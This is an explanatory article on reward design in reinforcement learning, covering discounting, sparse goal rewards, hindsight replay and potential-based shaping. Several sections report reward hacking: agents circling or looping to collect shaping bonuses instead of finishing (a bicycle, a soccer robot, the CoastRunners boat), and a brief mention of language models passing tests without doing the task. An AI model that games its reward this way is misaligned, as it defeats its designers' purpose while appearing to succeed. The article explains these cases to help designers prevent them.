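# Goal rewards, penalties and exploration incentives in reinforcement learning

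## Rewards, goals and exploration: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total. Engineers have used the method to play backgammon and Go, control robots and train language models. In every case, somebody has to write the reward function, the rule that sets how much reward each outcome earns. The agent then learns whatever behaviour that rule rewards, including behaviour the rule's author did not intend.

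The designer of a reward function can reward the agent only for reaching the goal. Other options are to reward progress along the way, penalize undesired states, set constraints outside the reward, reward visits to unfamiliar states, or reward similarity to a trajectory that someone considers ideal. Each option affects both the behavior the agent learns and how much of its environment it explores before settling on that behavior.

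### A robot and a dock

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as Markov decision processes, or MDPs, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto lay out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. At each time step, the agent observes the state and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. For example, if a robot's wheels slip when the floor is wet from rain, the state should include how wet the floor is.

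For example, a robot must reach a dock by one of two routes. The short route takes 4 moves, but the second move runs along a ledge, where the robot falls 10% of the time. The long route takes 8 moves and is safe. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and a fall ends it. The state is the robot's position, the actions are the moves available there, and the only element of chance is whether the robot falls from the ledge. The robot receives a reward of 1 on the move that brings it to the dock and 0 on every other move, including one on which it falls.

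A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state. For this robot only two policies need comparing, the one that takes the short route and the one that takes the long route. The standard of comparison is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. A reward on move n is multiplied by γ to the power n−1. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and later rewards count more as γ approaches 1. In tasks that never end, discounting also keeps the total reward finite. Without it, a reward of 1 per step forever would add up to infinity, but with γ = 0.9 it adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

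The robot's discount factor is 0.9. Because the ledge involves chance, the sensible quantity to compare is the expected return, the average over many trips:

Short route: 0.9 × 0.9³ = 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656

Long route: 0.9⁷ = 0.478

An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's from every state, and every finite MDP has at least one such policy. In this MDP, the optimal action at the start is to take the ledge. So a reward only for reaching the dock favours a route on which the robot falls one trip in ten, even though the designer made no mistake and intended no harm.

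The robot prefers the ledge because the long route takes four extra moves. Discounting over those moves removes 34% of the reward's value, whereas the risk of falling removes only 10%, the same as one move of delay. At this discount factor, the long route would be better only if the robot fell more than 34% of the time. If the risk stays the same, the long route becomes better once the designer raises the discount factor above about 0.974. With no discounting, the long route is worth 1 and the ledge 0.9. The discount factor can change the robot's choice even though the reward function stays the same, so a designer who uses 0.9 out of habit has made a decision about safety, probably without noticing.

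### Learning from reward, and the need to explore

That calculation used a map of the routes and the odds on the ledge, which a learning agent typically doesn't have at the start. A value-based learner estimates the expected return from each action in each state, called the Q-value. After every move, it shifts the Q-value of the action it took toward the reward it received plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action. It mostly takes the action with the highest Q-value. A policy-gradient learner adjusts the policy directly by running episodes, adding up the rewards and raising the probability of the actions that came before high returns.

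Correct Q-values can be calculated backwards from the dock. The last move of the short route is worth 1, and the move before it is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The ledge move is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, the product of the chance of staying on, the discount and the value of the position beyond. Discounting once more gives the 0.656 at the start. Sutton and Barto present this relation between successive values as the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected reward on the next move plus the discounted value of the state it leads to.

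A learner has to discover these numbers by moving around. Suppose all the robot's estimates start at 0 and its first successful trip goes the long way. The estimates along the long route rise above 0, and after a few more trips the estimate at the starting point does too. The estimate for the short route stays at 0 because the robot has never tried it. If the robot always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will go the long way forever and never learn that the short route would bring more reward. Acting on current estimates is exploitation, and trying something else to improve the estimates is exploration. A crude but common remedy is to act at random now and then. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) trained a value-based learner that normally picked a random action on 10% of its steps.

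To learn by exploration that it falls off the ledge one time in ten, the robot has to go along the ledge many times and fall more than once. In a simulator this only takes computing time, but with a real machine the falls can destroy robots. The robot uses its estimates to choose actions and learns those estimates from rewards, so any change to the reward function also changes which parts of the world it visits and what it can learn.

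### Three jobs for one number

Designers use a reward function to specify the task, guide the learner toward a solution, and discourage harm along the way.

In the textbook account, the reward's role is to specify the task. Sutton and Barto put forward the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined how far this holds when the reward may depend on the current state and action but not on the history, and proved that some tasks cannot be expressed this way. One of their counterexamples has two states, each with a careful and a careless action. The designer accepts every policy except the one that is careless in both states, and wants the three acceptable policies to score equally well and better than the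 fourth. No such reward exists, because if carelessness in either state alone doesn't lower a policy's score, carelessness in both doesn't lower it either. If the acceptable policies may differ slightly in value, a small penalty for each careless action solves the problem. Abel and colleagues also supply algorithms that check, in a reasonable amount of computing time, whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment, and construct it if so. For a task as simple as reaching a dock, any trouble usually comes from something other than the lack of a suitable reward.

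Some of it lies in guidance. The dock reward is sparse, meaning that it rarely varies from step to step, and a robot that starts out moving at random learns nothing from it until it blunders into the dock. Designers often respond with a dense reward, one that gives different feedback at most steps, typically by adding shaping rewards, which are extra payments meant to speed up learning without being part of the task. Sorg's thesis makes the separation between task and guidance explicit. It has one reward function with which the designer evaluates the agent and another from which the agent learns. The designer's problem is then to choose the second so as to do well on the first:

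R* = the R, among the candidates, that maximises E[U(h)]

where h is the history that results when an agent learning from R acts in the environment, and U(h) is the designer's own score for that history. Why would the two functions ever differ? Guo, Singh and Lewis (2013), in *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents*, give the condition: an agent with no limits on its abilities can do no better than to pursue the designer's own reward, but an agent with limited time, memory or computing power may do better on a different one. On this view guidance exists to make up for the learner's weaknesses, and a reward that helps one learner need not help another.

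Sorg tested the idea in a small grid world with an endless supply of worms in one corner and of fish in another. The designer's score was 0.04 for eating a worm and 1 for eating a fish, but the agent could get a fish only by carrying a worm across the grid without eating it. Sorg searched by brute force for the best reward to give the agent at each of its three levels of hunger, repeating the search for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. The reward from the search beat the designer's own at every lifetime, even after Sorg added the best constant to the designer's, though the margin was small for the shorter lifetimes. The best reward also changed with the agent's lifetime. Up to 25,000 steps it produced agents that lived almost entirely on worms, and from 26,000 steps on it produced agents that fished, a skill that took one of them about 12,000 steps to learn. This is decent evidence that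 the best reward for guiding an agent can differ from the one that defines its task. However, the grid was only 6 × 6, and the search had to run the agent many times to find the best reward, which is hard to do on a large problem.

*Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out that many tasks implicitly require the agent never to enter certain failure states. This requirement is commonly expressed as a large penalty for failure. The dock reward has no such penalty, so a robot that falls off the ledge earns 0, the same as a robot that never leaves its starting point. Abel and colleagues make the same observation about a textbook grid world with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. If the task is to reach the goal as fast as possible, its definition doesn't distinguish between walking into the fire and standing still. Most robot owners would make that distinction, and they have to express it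 either as a penalty in the reward or as a constraint outside it, which is a limit on expected cost that applies no matter how much reward the agent could gain by exceeding it.

In practice, designers often use one number for all of these purposes. Sutton and Barto describe a can-collecting robot that earns 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. The 1 defines the task and the −3 discourages harm, but the agent only maximises the sum, so three extra cans offset one rescue. Sorg gives the example of a self-driving car whose designer rewards arrival and punishes crashes, then finds the car driving on the shoulder because the reward includes no penalty for it. Penalties meant to prevent harm also affect learning. In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) note that when an agent must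 reach a target while avoiding obstacles, low collision penalties can produce reckless movement and high ones can discourage exploration.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 expert practitioners to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings for a simple grid world. Although the experts were given the true measure of success, 53% wrote reward functions whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended. The researchers trace part of the problem to the experts' tendency to judge how good each action was in its situation, taken by itself, whereas the algorithm adds rewards up over time. In the grid world, the agent's task is to keep itself fed, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A designer might add a reward for having drunk purely as guidance, but if that reward is too large, the best policy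 is to walk to the water and stay there drinking. This is an example of reward hacking, which means obtaining high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose.

Sutton and Barto advise using the reward only for the first job, stating what the designer wants achieved. Booth and colleagues report that practitioners seldom follow this advice because sparse rewards can be so hard to learn from. The dock robot example also shows that rewarding only the goal can lead a machine to travel along a ledge. This leaves open which of the three jobs the reward should do, and how much that would hinder exploration.

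## Rewarding only the goal

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto use chess to illustrate their advice that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program should earn reward only for winning, not for capturing pieces or controlling the centre, because a program rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces even when this loses the game. Designers can instead put their knowledge of good play into the program's initial policy or value estimates.

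### Why reward only success

The argument for this advice needs four premises:

1. The designer knows the goal better than the route to it.
2. The designer can test whether the agent has reached the goal.
3. The test captures everything the designer cares about.
4. The learner reaches the goal often enough to learn from it.

When all four are true, a goal reward is hard to improve on. The agent can't collect reward for anything the designer doesn't want, and it may find a route the designer wouldn't have thought of.

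Designers usually know the goal better than the route. Anyone can say that a box should end up on a shelf, but few people could write down the motor commands that put it there. Engineers who already have a good solution are an exception, but even they don't have to put their knowledge into the reward. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to lift a box to a point in the air. Training didn't work at first, so they recorded a single state in which the gripper already held the box and started half of the training episodes from there. The reward still depended only on where the box was.

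Success is easy to test for in chess or a maze but hard to test for in a task like writing a moving speech, where competent judges disagree. Physical tasks need a tolerance, since a robot arm never puts a box at exactly the right coordinates. Andrychowicz and colleagues counted a push as successful if the box ended within 7 cm of its target.

For most tasks outside games, the test probably doesn't capture everything that matters. The dock robot's reward, for example, ignores its falls. An agent may also find a way to pass the test without doing the task, which has become a prominent problem in training language models.

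Whether the agent can reach the goal depends on the task and on the policy it starts with. Most research on goal rewards has focused on this question, because an agent that never reaches the goal learns nothing.

### Three forms of goal reward

Designers write goal rewards in three main ways. In the table, T is the number of moves the agent takes to reach the goal, and H is the number of moves in a fixed-length episode.

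| Form | Reward | End of the episode | Return for arriving on move T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward | 1 on the move that reaches the goal, otherwise 0 | At the goal | γ^(T−1) |
| Time at the goal | 1 for every step at the goal, otherwise 0 | After H moves | H − T + 1, if the agent stays there (no discounting) |
| Step cost | −1 for every step | At the goal | −T (no discounting) |

The success reward needs discounting to give the agent an incentive to finish quickly. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a designer who gives a maze robot a reward of 1 for escaping, doesn't discount it, and sees no improvement. Every policy that eventually escapes has a return of 1, however long the robot wanders first.

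The three reward forms have the same best policy if they use the same discount factor, there is no time limit, and the agent can stay at the goal. Reaching the goal on move T gives a return of γ^(T−1) under the success reward, γ^(T−1)/(1 − γ) under time at the goal, and −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) under the step cost. Each return is γ^T times a positive constant, minus another constant under the step cost, so all three forms rank policies in the same order.

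A discounted success reward and an undiscounted step cost can rank routes differently. Suppose one route always takes 10 moves, and a second takes 2 moves half the time and 30 moves the other half. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected success reward is 0.387 for the first route and 0.474 for the second, so the second ranks higher. With the undiscounted step cost, the expected totals are −10 and −16, so the first ranks higher. Discounting makes an agent willing to risk long delays for a chance of arriving early, which may or may not be what the designer wants.

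A fixed episode length can affect the policy as much as a discount factor. If the dock robot earns 1 for every step at the dock in an episode of 20 moves, the expected return is 0.9 × 17 = 15.3 for the ledge and 13 for the long route. In episodes longer than 43 moves, the long route is better, because the risk of falling then loses more reward on average than the four extra moves.

A step cost works properly only if reaching the goal is the sole way to end the episode, since a fall that ended it would spare the robot the remaining costs. Suppose instead that somebody carries the fallen robot back to the start, adding K steps to the episode. The ledge route then takes 4.2 + K/9 steps on average, against 8 for the long route, so the robot should take the long route if K is more than 34. The designer has to specify how bad a fall is, but can do so in units of time.

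### Finding the goal by chance

Because a goal reward is sparse, the agent first has to reach the goal by chance. Suppose this takes ten choices in a row among four actions, with only one right action each time. A learner that chooses at random will succeed once in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 tries on average. At one try per second that is 12 days, and an eleventh choice would make it almost seven weeks. With a success reward, every failed try returns 0, so a value-based learner has no reason to change its estimates and a policy-gradient learner has no high return to learn from. (A step cost does lower the estimates for actions the agent has tried, which pushes it toward untried ones.)

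The starting policy greatly affects how often the learner succeeds. If it picks the right action half the time instead of a quarter of the time, the learner succeeds once in 1,024 tries.

Real tasks usually have many acceptable sequences of actions, so the odds are better than such a count suggests, but they can still be hopeless. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, ran a random policy on three simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to put a block in a bin, a lid on a box or a peg in a hole. It never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each task.

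The usual response is a dense reward, but Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, argue that designers give up on goal rewards too early. They used Reacher, a simulated task in which an arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target on a plane. The hard version has a smaller target than the easy one. They trained agents with three reward functions:

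- The guiding reward was minus the distance to the target, or 1 when the fingertip was inside it. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps.
- The contact reward was 1 for each step inside the target and 0 otherwise, also for 1,000 steps.
- The minimum-time reward was a step cost of −1 until the fingertip reached the target and had almost stopped moving.

In the minimum-time version, an arm that ran out of time moved to a new starting position, but the target stayed where it was. The step penalties kept adding up, and each reset added a further penalty. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an agent that timed out three times and then reached the target in 25 steps would have a return of −385.

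Vasan and colleagues trained 30 agents with each reward, using the same learning algorithm and settings. The agents with the guiding reward learned fastest, followed by those with the contact reward. Those with the step cost learned most slowly and erratically. After training, however, the step-cost agents reached the target about three times faster on the easy version and about twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed inside it longer. Even when all the agents were scored by the guiding reward, the step-cost agents did about as well as the guiding-reward agents on the easy version and better on the hard one.

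This is good evidence that fast learning and a good final policy can require different rewards. Episode length is probably part of the reason. An agent given the contact reward loses about 5% of a return close to 1,000 if it reaches the target 50 steps late, whereas the same delay could double the total penalty for an agent penalized at every step. However, only the minimum-time version required the arm to stop at the target, and this difference in the task, rather than in the reward, may explain some of the extra time its agents spent there. A simple distance reward is also a fairly weak representative of dense rewards in general.

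#### Predicting whether a goal reward will work

Vasan and colleagues also looked for a way to predict whether an agent could learn from a step cost alone. They let an untrained policy act at random for 20,000 steps and counted how often it hit the goal. The count depended heavily on the time limit. A long limit gives the agent more time to reach the goal by chance, but it also leaves the agent stuck for longer when it wanders somewhere useless. They then trained agents with different time limits on Reacher and on a task in which a robot must swing a ball into a cup. Agents learned better with time limits under which the untrained policy had hit the goal more often.

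From these results, Vasan and colleagues judged 10 hits in 20,000 steps to be enough. Their agents learned from a memory of the last 100,000 steps, drawn in batches of 256. At that hit rate, the memory holds about 50 arrivals at the goal, and roughly one batch in eight includes one of them. The threshold would presumably change with a larger memory or larger batches, so it is a rule of thumb for their setup. Since only the goal ends an episode, the designer can change the time limit without changing the task, and Vasan and colleagues recommend tuning it like any other setting of the learner.

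They tested the rule on four real robots that learned from camera images. Two were arms, one looking for a bean bag on a table and the other reaching for a red blob on a screen. The other two were small mobile robots, one driving to a green sticky note and the other to its charger. Success meant the target filled enough of the camera image, for example 12% for the bean bag. For the bean-bag arm, the average number of initial hits was 13.0 with a 6-second limit and 7.8 with a 30-second limit. With suitable limits, all four tasks met the threshold, and the robots learned them in five runs each, with 1.1 to 4.4 hours of experience per run.

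A goal reward can therefore work on physical machines without a simulator. The tests provide less evidence about whether robots below the threshold would have failed, because the researchers mostly chose limits that put the robots above it. On the two arms, they also compared the step cost with a guiding reward. The step-cost policies were only marginally faster, so the twofold and threefold gains in simulation may be unusually large.

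Rewarding only correct solutions failed more clearly on one puzzle in a more recent experiment. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a video-generation model to solve puzzles by producing a video of the solution. After training it on correct solutions, they had it generate 16 videos per puzzle and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. With a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else, 1,000 training steps raised its success rate from 66.1% to 72.9% on mazes, but only from 2.4% to 2.5% on FlowFree, a puzzle that requires connecting pairs of coloured dots without crossing paths.

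Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by the starting success rate. If all 16 videos in a puzzle's group fail, they all score 0, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from that puzzle. This can't be quite the whole explanation. If every FlowFree puzzle were equally hard, about a third of the groups would still contain at least one success at a success rate of 2.4%. Perhaps the successes were concentrated on a few easy puzzles, or a single success per group taught the model too little.

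A denser reward, with partial credit for features such as connected paths, led to success rates of 7.9% on FlowFree and 72.2% on mazes. With 1,000 test puzzles per task, the gain on FlowFree, where success was rare, is far too large to be chance. The 0.7-point difference on mazes, where success was common, could easily be due to chance.

### Sparse rewards and hidden bottlenecks

Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) show in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* that a task can get harder as its rewards get denser. They define reward density as the share of all possible transitions (moves from one state to another) that give more than the usual reward, which is typically 0. In a small grid with 101 transitions, 3 reached the goal, so the density was 3/101 = 0.0297. They then removed up to four unrewarded transitions, which raised the density to as much as 3/97 = 0.0309. As the density rose, a randomly moving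 agent reached the goal less often.

This happens because the measure counts transitions regardless of where they lead. Removing a useful but unrewarded transition makes the reward function look denser, even though it makes the goal harder to reach. The hit rate that Vasan and colleagues measured avoids this problem because it counts how often the agent reaches the goal.

A goal is often hard to find because of a bottleneck, a set of transitions that every route to the goal must pass through. Molinghen and Lenaerts say that a bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics if none of those transitions earns a reward. They studied a game in which four agents must cross laser beams to reach an exit. An agent can block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass, but it dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. The reward is 1 for reaching the exit or collecting a gem, −1 for dying, and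 0 for blocking or crossing a beam. The agents must therefore learn to cooperate at the lasers long before that cooperation leads to a reward.

Two algorithms designed to find useful subgoals, MASER and HAVEN, did no better in this game than VDN, a standard algorithm that doesn't look for subgoals. Once Molinghen and Lenaerts rewarded the crossings, both algorithms learned the task easily. They seemed able to exploit subgoals only when reaching them was already rewarded.

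The timing of those rewards matters too. On a smaller map, Molinghen and Lenaerts rewarded the agents the first time they crossed each laser, using a shaping reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. They delayed this reward by 0 to 4 steps and trained agents with 30 random seeds for each delay. Longer delays led to worse policies, even though the reward density stayed the same. To judge whether a goal reward will work, a designer should therefore look for bottlenecks that the agent is unlikely to pass by chance, instead of counting the states that carry a reward.

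### Hindsight experience replay

If the agent almost never reaches the goal, one alternative to a dense reward is to learn from the places it does reach. Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another. It works with any learner that can reuse old experience, including experience from a different policy. The policy and the value estimates take the goal as an input, so one network learns to reach many goals. Training then goes as follows:

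1. Choose a goal and run an episode in which the agent tries to reach it.
2. Store every move in memory, with a reward of 0 if it achieved the goal and −1 if it didn't.
3. Pick one or more states that the agent reached during the episode, and treat them as if they had been the goal.
4. Work out the rewards again for each substitute goal, and store those versions of the moves as well.
5. Update the networks on random samples from memory, and start again.

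Suppose the dock robot sets out for the dock and ends up at a doorway. Every move earns −1, so the rewards don't show which moves were better. If the trip is relabelled as an attempt to reach the doorway, it counts as a success, and the robot learns which moves lead there. The relabelled experience is still accurate because the goal influences which moves the robot chooses but not what those moves do. If the doorway is on the way to the dock, the robot can now reach it reliably and explore from there, so the goals it can reach gradually become harder.

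Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrated the method on a puzzle in which each action flips one bit in a string of zeros and ones, and the agent must produce a target string. A standard value-based learner, DQN, solved the puzzle for strings of up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it easily handled 50 bits. About a thousand trillion (2⁵⁰) strings have that length, so the agent must have generalised from the strings it had reached to ones it had never seen.

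They then trained a simulated arm to push a box, slide a puck to a place beyond its reach, and lift a box into the air. Without relabelling, the learner solved none of these tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states helped only a little, and only with sliding. With relabelling, the arm solved all three almost perfectly. Relabelling worked best with four or eight substitute goals for each move, chosen from states that the arm reached later in the same episode. More than eight made the results worse, because too little of the training data then kept its original goals.

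The method helped even when the researchers cared about only one goal, though training on several was faster. When they replaced the goal reward with simple rewards based on distance, training failed on every task, with or without relabelling. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all, probably because clumsy pushes in the wrong direction reduced its reward. On a real robot, the lifting policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in all 5 after retraining with noise added to its observations.

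To use relabelling, the designer needs a rule that turns any state into a goal that the state satisfies, and a way to recompute the reward for that goal. The agent must also reach states worth learning from. If the arm never touches the box, every substitute goal is the box's starting position, and the arm learns nothing about moving it. This may be why hindsight replay did badly on the harder tasks that Liu and colleagues used, where an agent that aimed only for the final goal rarely reached it.

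### Single-goal contrastive learning

Liu and colleagues found a method that did solve those tasks, without a reward function. The designer supplies one example of the goal state, such as the block sitting in the bin. The agent tries to maximize the discounted share of its time that it spends in that state. When the number of states is finite, this is equivalent to a reward of 1 for every step at the goal, so the method still amounts to rewarding only the goal. It differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in how it estimates value.

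One network turns the current state and action into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a possible future state. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score. To train the networks, the algorithm takes a state and action from memory together with a state that followed some steps later, and raises their score. It lowers the score for future states drawn from elsewhere in memory, and this contrast between real and mismatched pairs gives the method its name. After enough training the score approximates

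log Q(s, a, g) − log ρ(g)

where Q(s, a, g) measures how likely the agent is to be in state g after taking action a in state s, and ρ(g) measures how common g is in its experience overall. A high score means that the action makes g more likely than usual. The policy learns to choose high-scoring actions for many different goals taken from memory, but when the agent collects new experience, it always aims for the one hard goal.

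Before the agent has reached that goal, its scores for it should be meaningless, so Liu and colleagues expected the method to explore badly. Instead, the agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts at putting the lid on the box, 9,329 at moving the block to the bin and 15,895 at inserting the peg. In a spiral maze, where a random policy had failed 400,000 times, it took 11,724 attempts. The arm learned to move its hand around, then to nudge the object, and then to pick it up, without being rewarded for these steps. The agent explored less as it began to succeed more often.

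The method did better than both a version that also practised on easier goals chosen by people and a standard algorithm with a dense reward. The second comparison calls for some caution, because other researchers had already solved the arm tasks with dense rewards. Each result used five random seeds.

Liu and colleagues said they didn't know why the method explores so well, but they ruled out some explanations. Training the policy only on the one goal made performance worse, so the method doesn't work simply by specialising in that goal. When they replaced the two networks with a single one that took in the state, action and goal together, the method stopped working, so the separate lists of numbers seem to be essential. They also gave an agent in a maze a goal it couldn't reach. The agent headed toward the goal, got stuck, and left much of the maze unexplored, which suggests that it explores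 only as far as pursuing its goal takes it.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. They found that the agent maximises an implicit reward that depends on the learned lists of numbers. As these lists change during training, the implicit reward encourages exploration until the agent reaches the goal and exploitation afterwards. The effect came from compressing the states into a few independent numbers and did not depend on neural networks. The researchers used this finding to adapt the method so that it takes safety into account while exploring. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) describes a related method that needs no goal, in which the agent earns more reward when the score between its current situation and its future is low.

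## Rewarding progress toward the goal

An agent that never finds the goal by chance can still learn if it is rewarded for getting closer. The idea of such shaping rewards comes from animal training. Parr (2024) gives the example, in the lecture slides *Shaping*, of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. A dog rewarded only for completing the whole task might never get a reward, so the trainer first rewards it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them.

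With a goal reward alone, the earlier sequence of ten four-way choices takes about a million random tries. If every right choice brings its own reward, the agent needs about four guesses per choice, or 40 in all. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of the field, describes a 2003 analysis in which Laud and DeJong generalized this idea. They define the reward horizon as the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When the horizon is short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the environment, however large the rest is.

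A reward that the designer meant only as a hint counts toward the agent's total like any other. If the agent can collect such rewards over and over, they may add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal.

### Bonuses that replaced the task

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal and did not punish it for driving away. In a passage that Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes, they report that the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. When the goal is far away, half of each circle brings the bicycle closer by roughly the circle's diameter and the other half takes it back. The agent earned reward on the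 first half and lost nothing on the second. (Parr blames a bonus for balancing instead, but Randløv and Alstrøm's own account is better evidence.)

Parr also describes a robot soccer player whose designers wanted it to score goals and added a reward for getting the ball. The robot learned to "vibrate" against the ball, touching it repeatedly without trying to score. His account gives no training details or scores, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it happens.

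OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a third case, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score points by hitting targets along the course, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around it. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would mean a finished race. Instead, their agent found a lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, timing its laps to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the track. Despite this, it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

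All three agents found a positive reward loop, a cycle of states that the agent can repeat for a net gain each time. The bicycle and the soccer robot had a goal reward, but the loop outweighed it. The boat was rewarded only for hitting targets, not for finishing, so circling in the lagoon earned more reward.

### A loop in the dock example

Even a small bonus can do this, as the dock robot from the earlier sections shows. Suppose the robot never falls, so the short route always succeeds in 4 moves. It still earns 1 for reaching the dock, with a discount factor of 0.9. To speed up learning, the designer adds a reward of 0.5 for every move that brings the robot closer to the dock, but no penalty for moving away.

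Going to the dock: 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) + 0.729 = 2.45

Stepping forward and back forever: 0.5 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.5/(1 − 0.81) = 2.63

So the robot does better by never reaching the dock. This loop beats docking once the bonus exceeds about 0.40. The robot can do even better by walking to within one move of the dock before stepping back and forth, which is worth 3.08. That policy beats docking once the bonus exceeds about 0.27, so a designer who checked only for loops at the starting point would set the limit on the bonus too high.

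A time limit would not help much, because even a robot that eventually docks can get more reward by delaying. When the robot is one move from the dock, docking at once is worth 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. If it steps back, steps forward and then docks, it gets 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1.5 = 1.665.

The designer could also make the dock reward larger. With a bonus of 0.5, any dock reward above about 1.87 removes the incentive to loop. If the discount factor is 0.99, the dock reward has to be above 24, because later rounds of the loop count almost as much as the first. Parr calls this kind of balancing tricky in practice, and the designer has to redo it whenever the bonus, the discount factor or the map changes.

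A step penalty discourages an agent from looping to collect progress bonuses only if the penalties over each loop add up to more than the bonuses. In Klassen's example, a bicycle moves along a row of positions toward a goal worth 100, with a penalty of 1 for every move and a bonus of 3 for every move in the right direction. One step forward and one step back together earn 3 − 2 = 1, so without discounting, a bicycle that repeats them forever earns an unlimited amount.

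The most natural fix, penalizing the dock robot 0.5 for every move away, nearly works. The robot gains 0.5 by stepping forward and loses 0.5 by stepping back, but the penalty comes one move later, when discounting has shrunk it to 0.45. Each round trip still yields a net gain of 0.05. Looping forever would bring only 0.26, too little to matter in this example, but it would be better if looping brought no gain.

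### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem altogether. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number that says how promising the state looks. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives its usual reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whichever potential the designer chooses.

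For the dock robot, let the potential be −0.5 times the number of moves left to the dock. The potential is then −2 at the starting point and 0 at the dock. The first move toward the dock gives a reward of 0.9 × (−1.5) + 2 = 0.65. The table compares three things the robot could do, assuming it can also stand still.

| Behaviour | Shaping reward on each move | Discounted total | Dock reward | Return |
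|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the dock | 0.65, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 | 2 | 0.729 | 2.729 |
| Step forward and back forever | 0.65, −0.30, 0.65, −0.30, … | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stand still forever | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, … | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All three collect 2 in shaping rewards, so their totals differ only in the dock reward. A single round trip still earns a positive net reward, as Bahrpeyma notes some such cycles do, but the robot can't gain by making round trips, because it would collect the same shaping rewards without them.

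#### Why the totals are equal

Write s₀ for the state where the agent starts, s₁ for the state after its first move, and so on. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel. In the same way, what the agent gains on arriving in s₂ it pays back on leaving s₂, and so on along the whole trajectory. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After T moves only the two ends remain:

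γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to the return of every policy from that state, so the best policy stays the same. For the dock robot, −Φ(s₀) is the 2 in the table.

The same argument works from any state s, so the correct Q-value of an action in the shaped task is its original Q-value minus Φ(s). Every action available in s loses the same amount, so the actions keep their order. Klassen points out that the same subtraction applies under every policy, not just the best one. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return under the original reward also falls 0.1 short under the shaped reward, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

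By the theorem, however, adding a potential preserves the best policy for the original reward, so it doesn't help if that reward is wrong. If OpenAI had kept the game's score and added a potential for progress around the course, the best policy would still have been to circle in the lagoon. To make the boat race, the designer first has to put a reward for finishing into the original function.

#### In what sense the form is necessary

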